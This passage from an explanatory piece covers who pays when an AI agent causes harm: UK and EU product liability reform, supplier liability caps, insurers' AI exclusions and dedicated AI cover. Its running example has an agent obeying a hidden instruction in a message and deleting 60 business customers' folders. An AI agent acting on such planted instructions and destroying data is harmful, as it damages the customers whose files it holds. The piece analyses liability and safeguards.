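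The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to Parliament, called the Act "no longer fit for purpose" in the terms of reference for its review, *Product Liability* (2025). Its consultation, described in *Product liability*, opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. The provisional proposals would bring Britain much closer to the EU directive. They cover software and AI systems, compensation for lost data, and a presumption of defect in cases where proof is exceptionally difficult.

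The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a law. Northern Ireland, however, has to implement the EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*, so a teacher in Belfast could have a claim against the supplier that a teacher in Manchester would not have.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, does not share the taskforce's confidence in existing law. It found that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against harms from AI assistants, as reported in MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds*. The two views can both be right, because the teacher may have a valid claim in principle but be unable to afford the experts needed to prove it, especially when only €3,000 is at stake.

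### How supplier contracts divide the risk

The archive will want its supplier to pay what the archive owes its customers. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) reports that buyers often bear the risk of what an agent does. Unless the buyer negotiates hard, suppliers typically provide the software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy, reliability and fitness for purpose.

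Many software contracts also cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees. Suppose the same message makes the agent delete folders belonging to 60 business customers, and the archive has to pay them £300,000. If the archive pays the supplier £24,000 a year, it can recover at most that amount under such a cap, or 8% of its loss. An English court can strike down an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms, but is less willing to do so when both sides are experienced businesses.

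The supplier may be in a similar position. A&O Shearman describes companies that build on others' models as a "squeezed middle", because they can owe their customers more than they can recover from the model's developer. In the EU, a liability cap in the archive's contract doesn't limit the teacher's claim against the supplier, because manufacturers can't use contracts to limit their liability to an injured person under the directive.

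The archive could ask for a higher cap on the supplier's liability for data loss, or ask the supplier to cover customers' claims. Airmic, an association of risk managers, recommends that contracts define performance carefully and give the customer the right to audit the supplier and be told about incidents. The archive should also check the supplier's insurance, because a start-up that promises to pay £300,000 may not have the money.

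### What insurers are doing

Many insurance policies were written before agents existed and don't mention them. Airmic warns that an AI incident can involve product liability, cyber, professional indemnity, general liability and crime policies. The archive's cyber policy might cover the cost of restoring data after unauthorised access, but the insurer could argue that the access was authorised because the agent used its own permissions.

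Some insurers, mostly in the United States, have begun to exclude AI from their policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at the time. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings, has offered American insurers optional exclusions for generative AI.

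Insurance exclusions for AI can be very broad. State of AI's anonymous guide *AI in Client-Facing Contracts* quotes a Hamilton exclusion that removes professional liability cover for claims "in any way involving" generative AI. A policy with that clause would not cover the deleted folders, and might not cover a claim over an ordinary report that an employee had edited with a chatbot.

Other insurers sell dedicated AI cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy for AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla first assesses a tool, and the policy can pay out if the tool later performs well below the assessed level. This might not help the archive, because if its agent resisted 98% of attacks when assessed and still does, the deletion would be one of the expected failures. In May 2026 the start-up Corgi launched cover for businesses against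 harms such as system failure and bad advice, according to Life Insurance International.

Insurers of agents increasingly want evidence of controls. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in 2025, sells cover linked to its own standard for agents, which requires regular technical testing. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) says such evidence is likely to matter more when insurers decide whether to offer cover. A company that follows Airmic's advice to keep logs and set approval points for agents would have evidence to show insurers.

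Clyde & Co also explains that insurers are nervous because a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay up to £200,000, and each customer has a 1% chance of a full claim in a year. The insurer expects to pay £2 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will pay fewer than 20 claims, or less than £4 million, in more than 99% of years. If all the agents share a model and fail together, it has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of owing £200 million.

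### Does liability lead to better assurance?

In theory, a company that has to pay for the harm its agent causes will spend money to prevent it. The supplier in Vilnius could make the agent ask before it deletes anything and keep deleted files for 30 days. Suppose these safeguards would cost €100,000 a year and prevent €400,000 of harm across all its customers. If the supplier had to pay for all the harm, it would add them. If it had to pay for only a fifth, the safeguards would save it €80,000, which is less than they cost.

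So the incentive depends on how much of their losses victims can recover. Contract caps and the directive's exclusions for businesses and financial losses reduce that share. Victims also recover less when claims are too small to pursue or too hard to prove.

Proof is hardest when several companies' agents are involved. Suppose another company's agent sorts the archive's email and passes on a summary without the sender's address. The archive's agent then mistakes the hidden instruction for a customer's request. Each supplier can say that its own agent worked as designed and blame the other's. If the evidence points equally to both, the teacher may be unable to show that either agent was probably defective, even with the directive's help.

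Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that English courts may ask whether a company materially contributed to the damage, instead of whether the damage would have happened without that contribution. They can also draw conclusions against a company that failed to keep records. But A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce thinks courts may struggle to hold providers of highly autonomous AI liable unless the law develops.

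Whittaker also notes that very few AI liability cases have reached the courts, so nobody can yet measure whether the threat of being sued makes agents safer. Insurers may have a quicker effect, because they can ask for logs, backups and test results before they sell a policy, without having to prove who caused a loss. This works only if they charge careful companies less, since charging every archive the same premium would give none of them a reason to pay for a backup.
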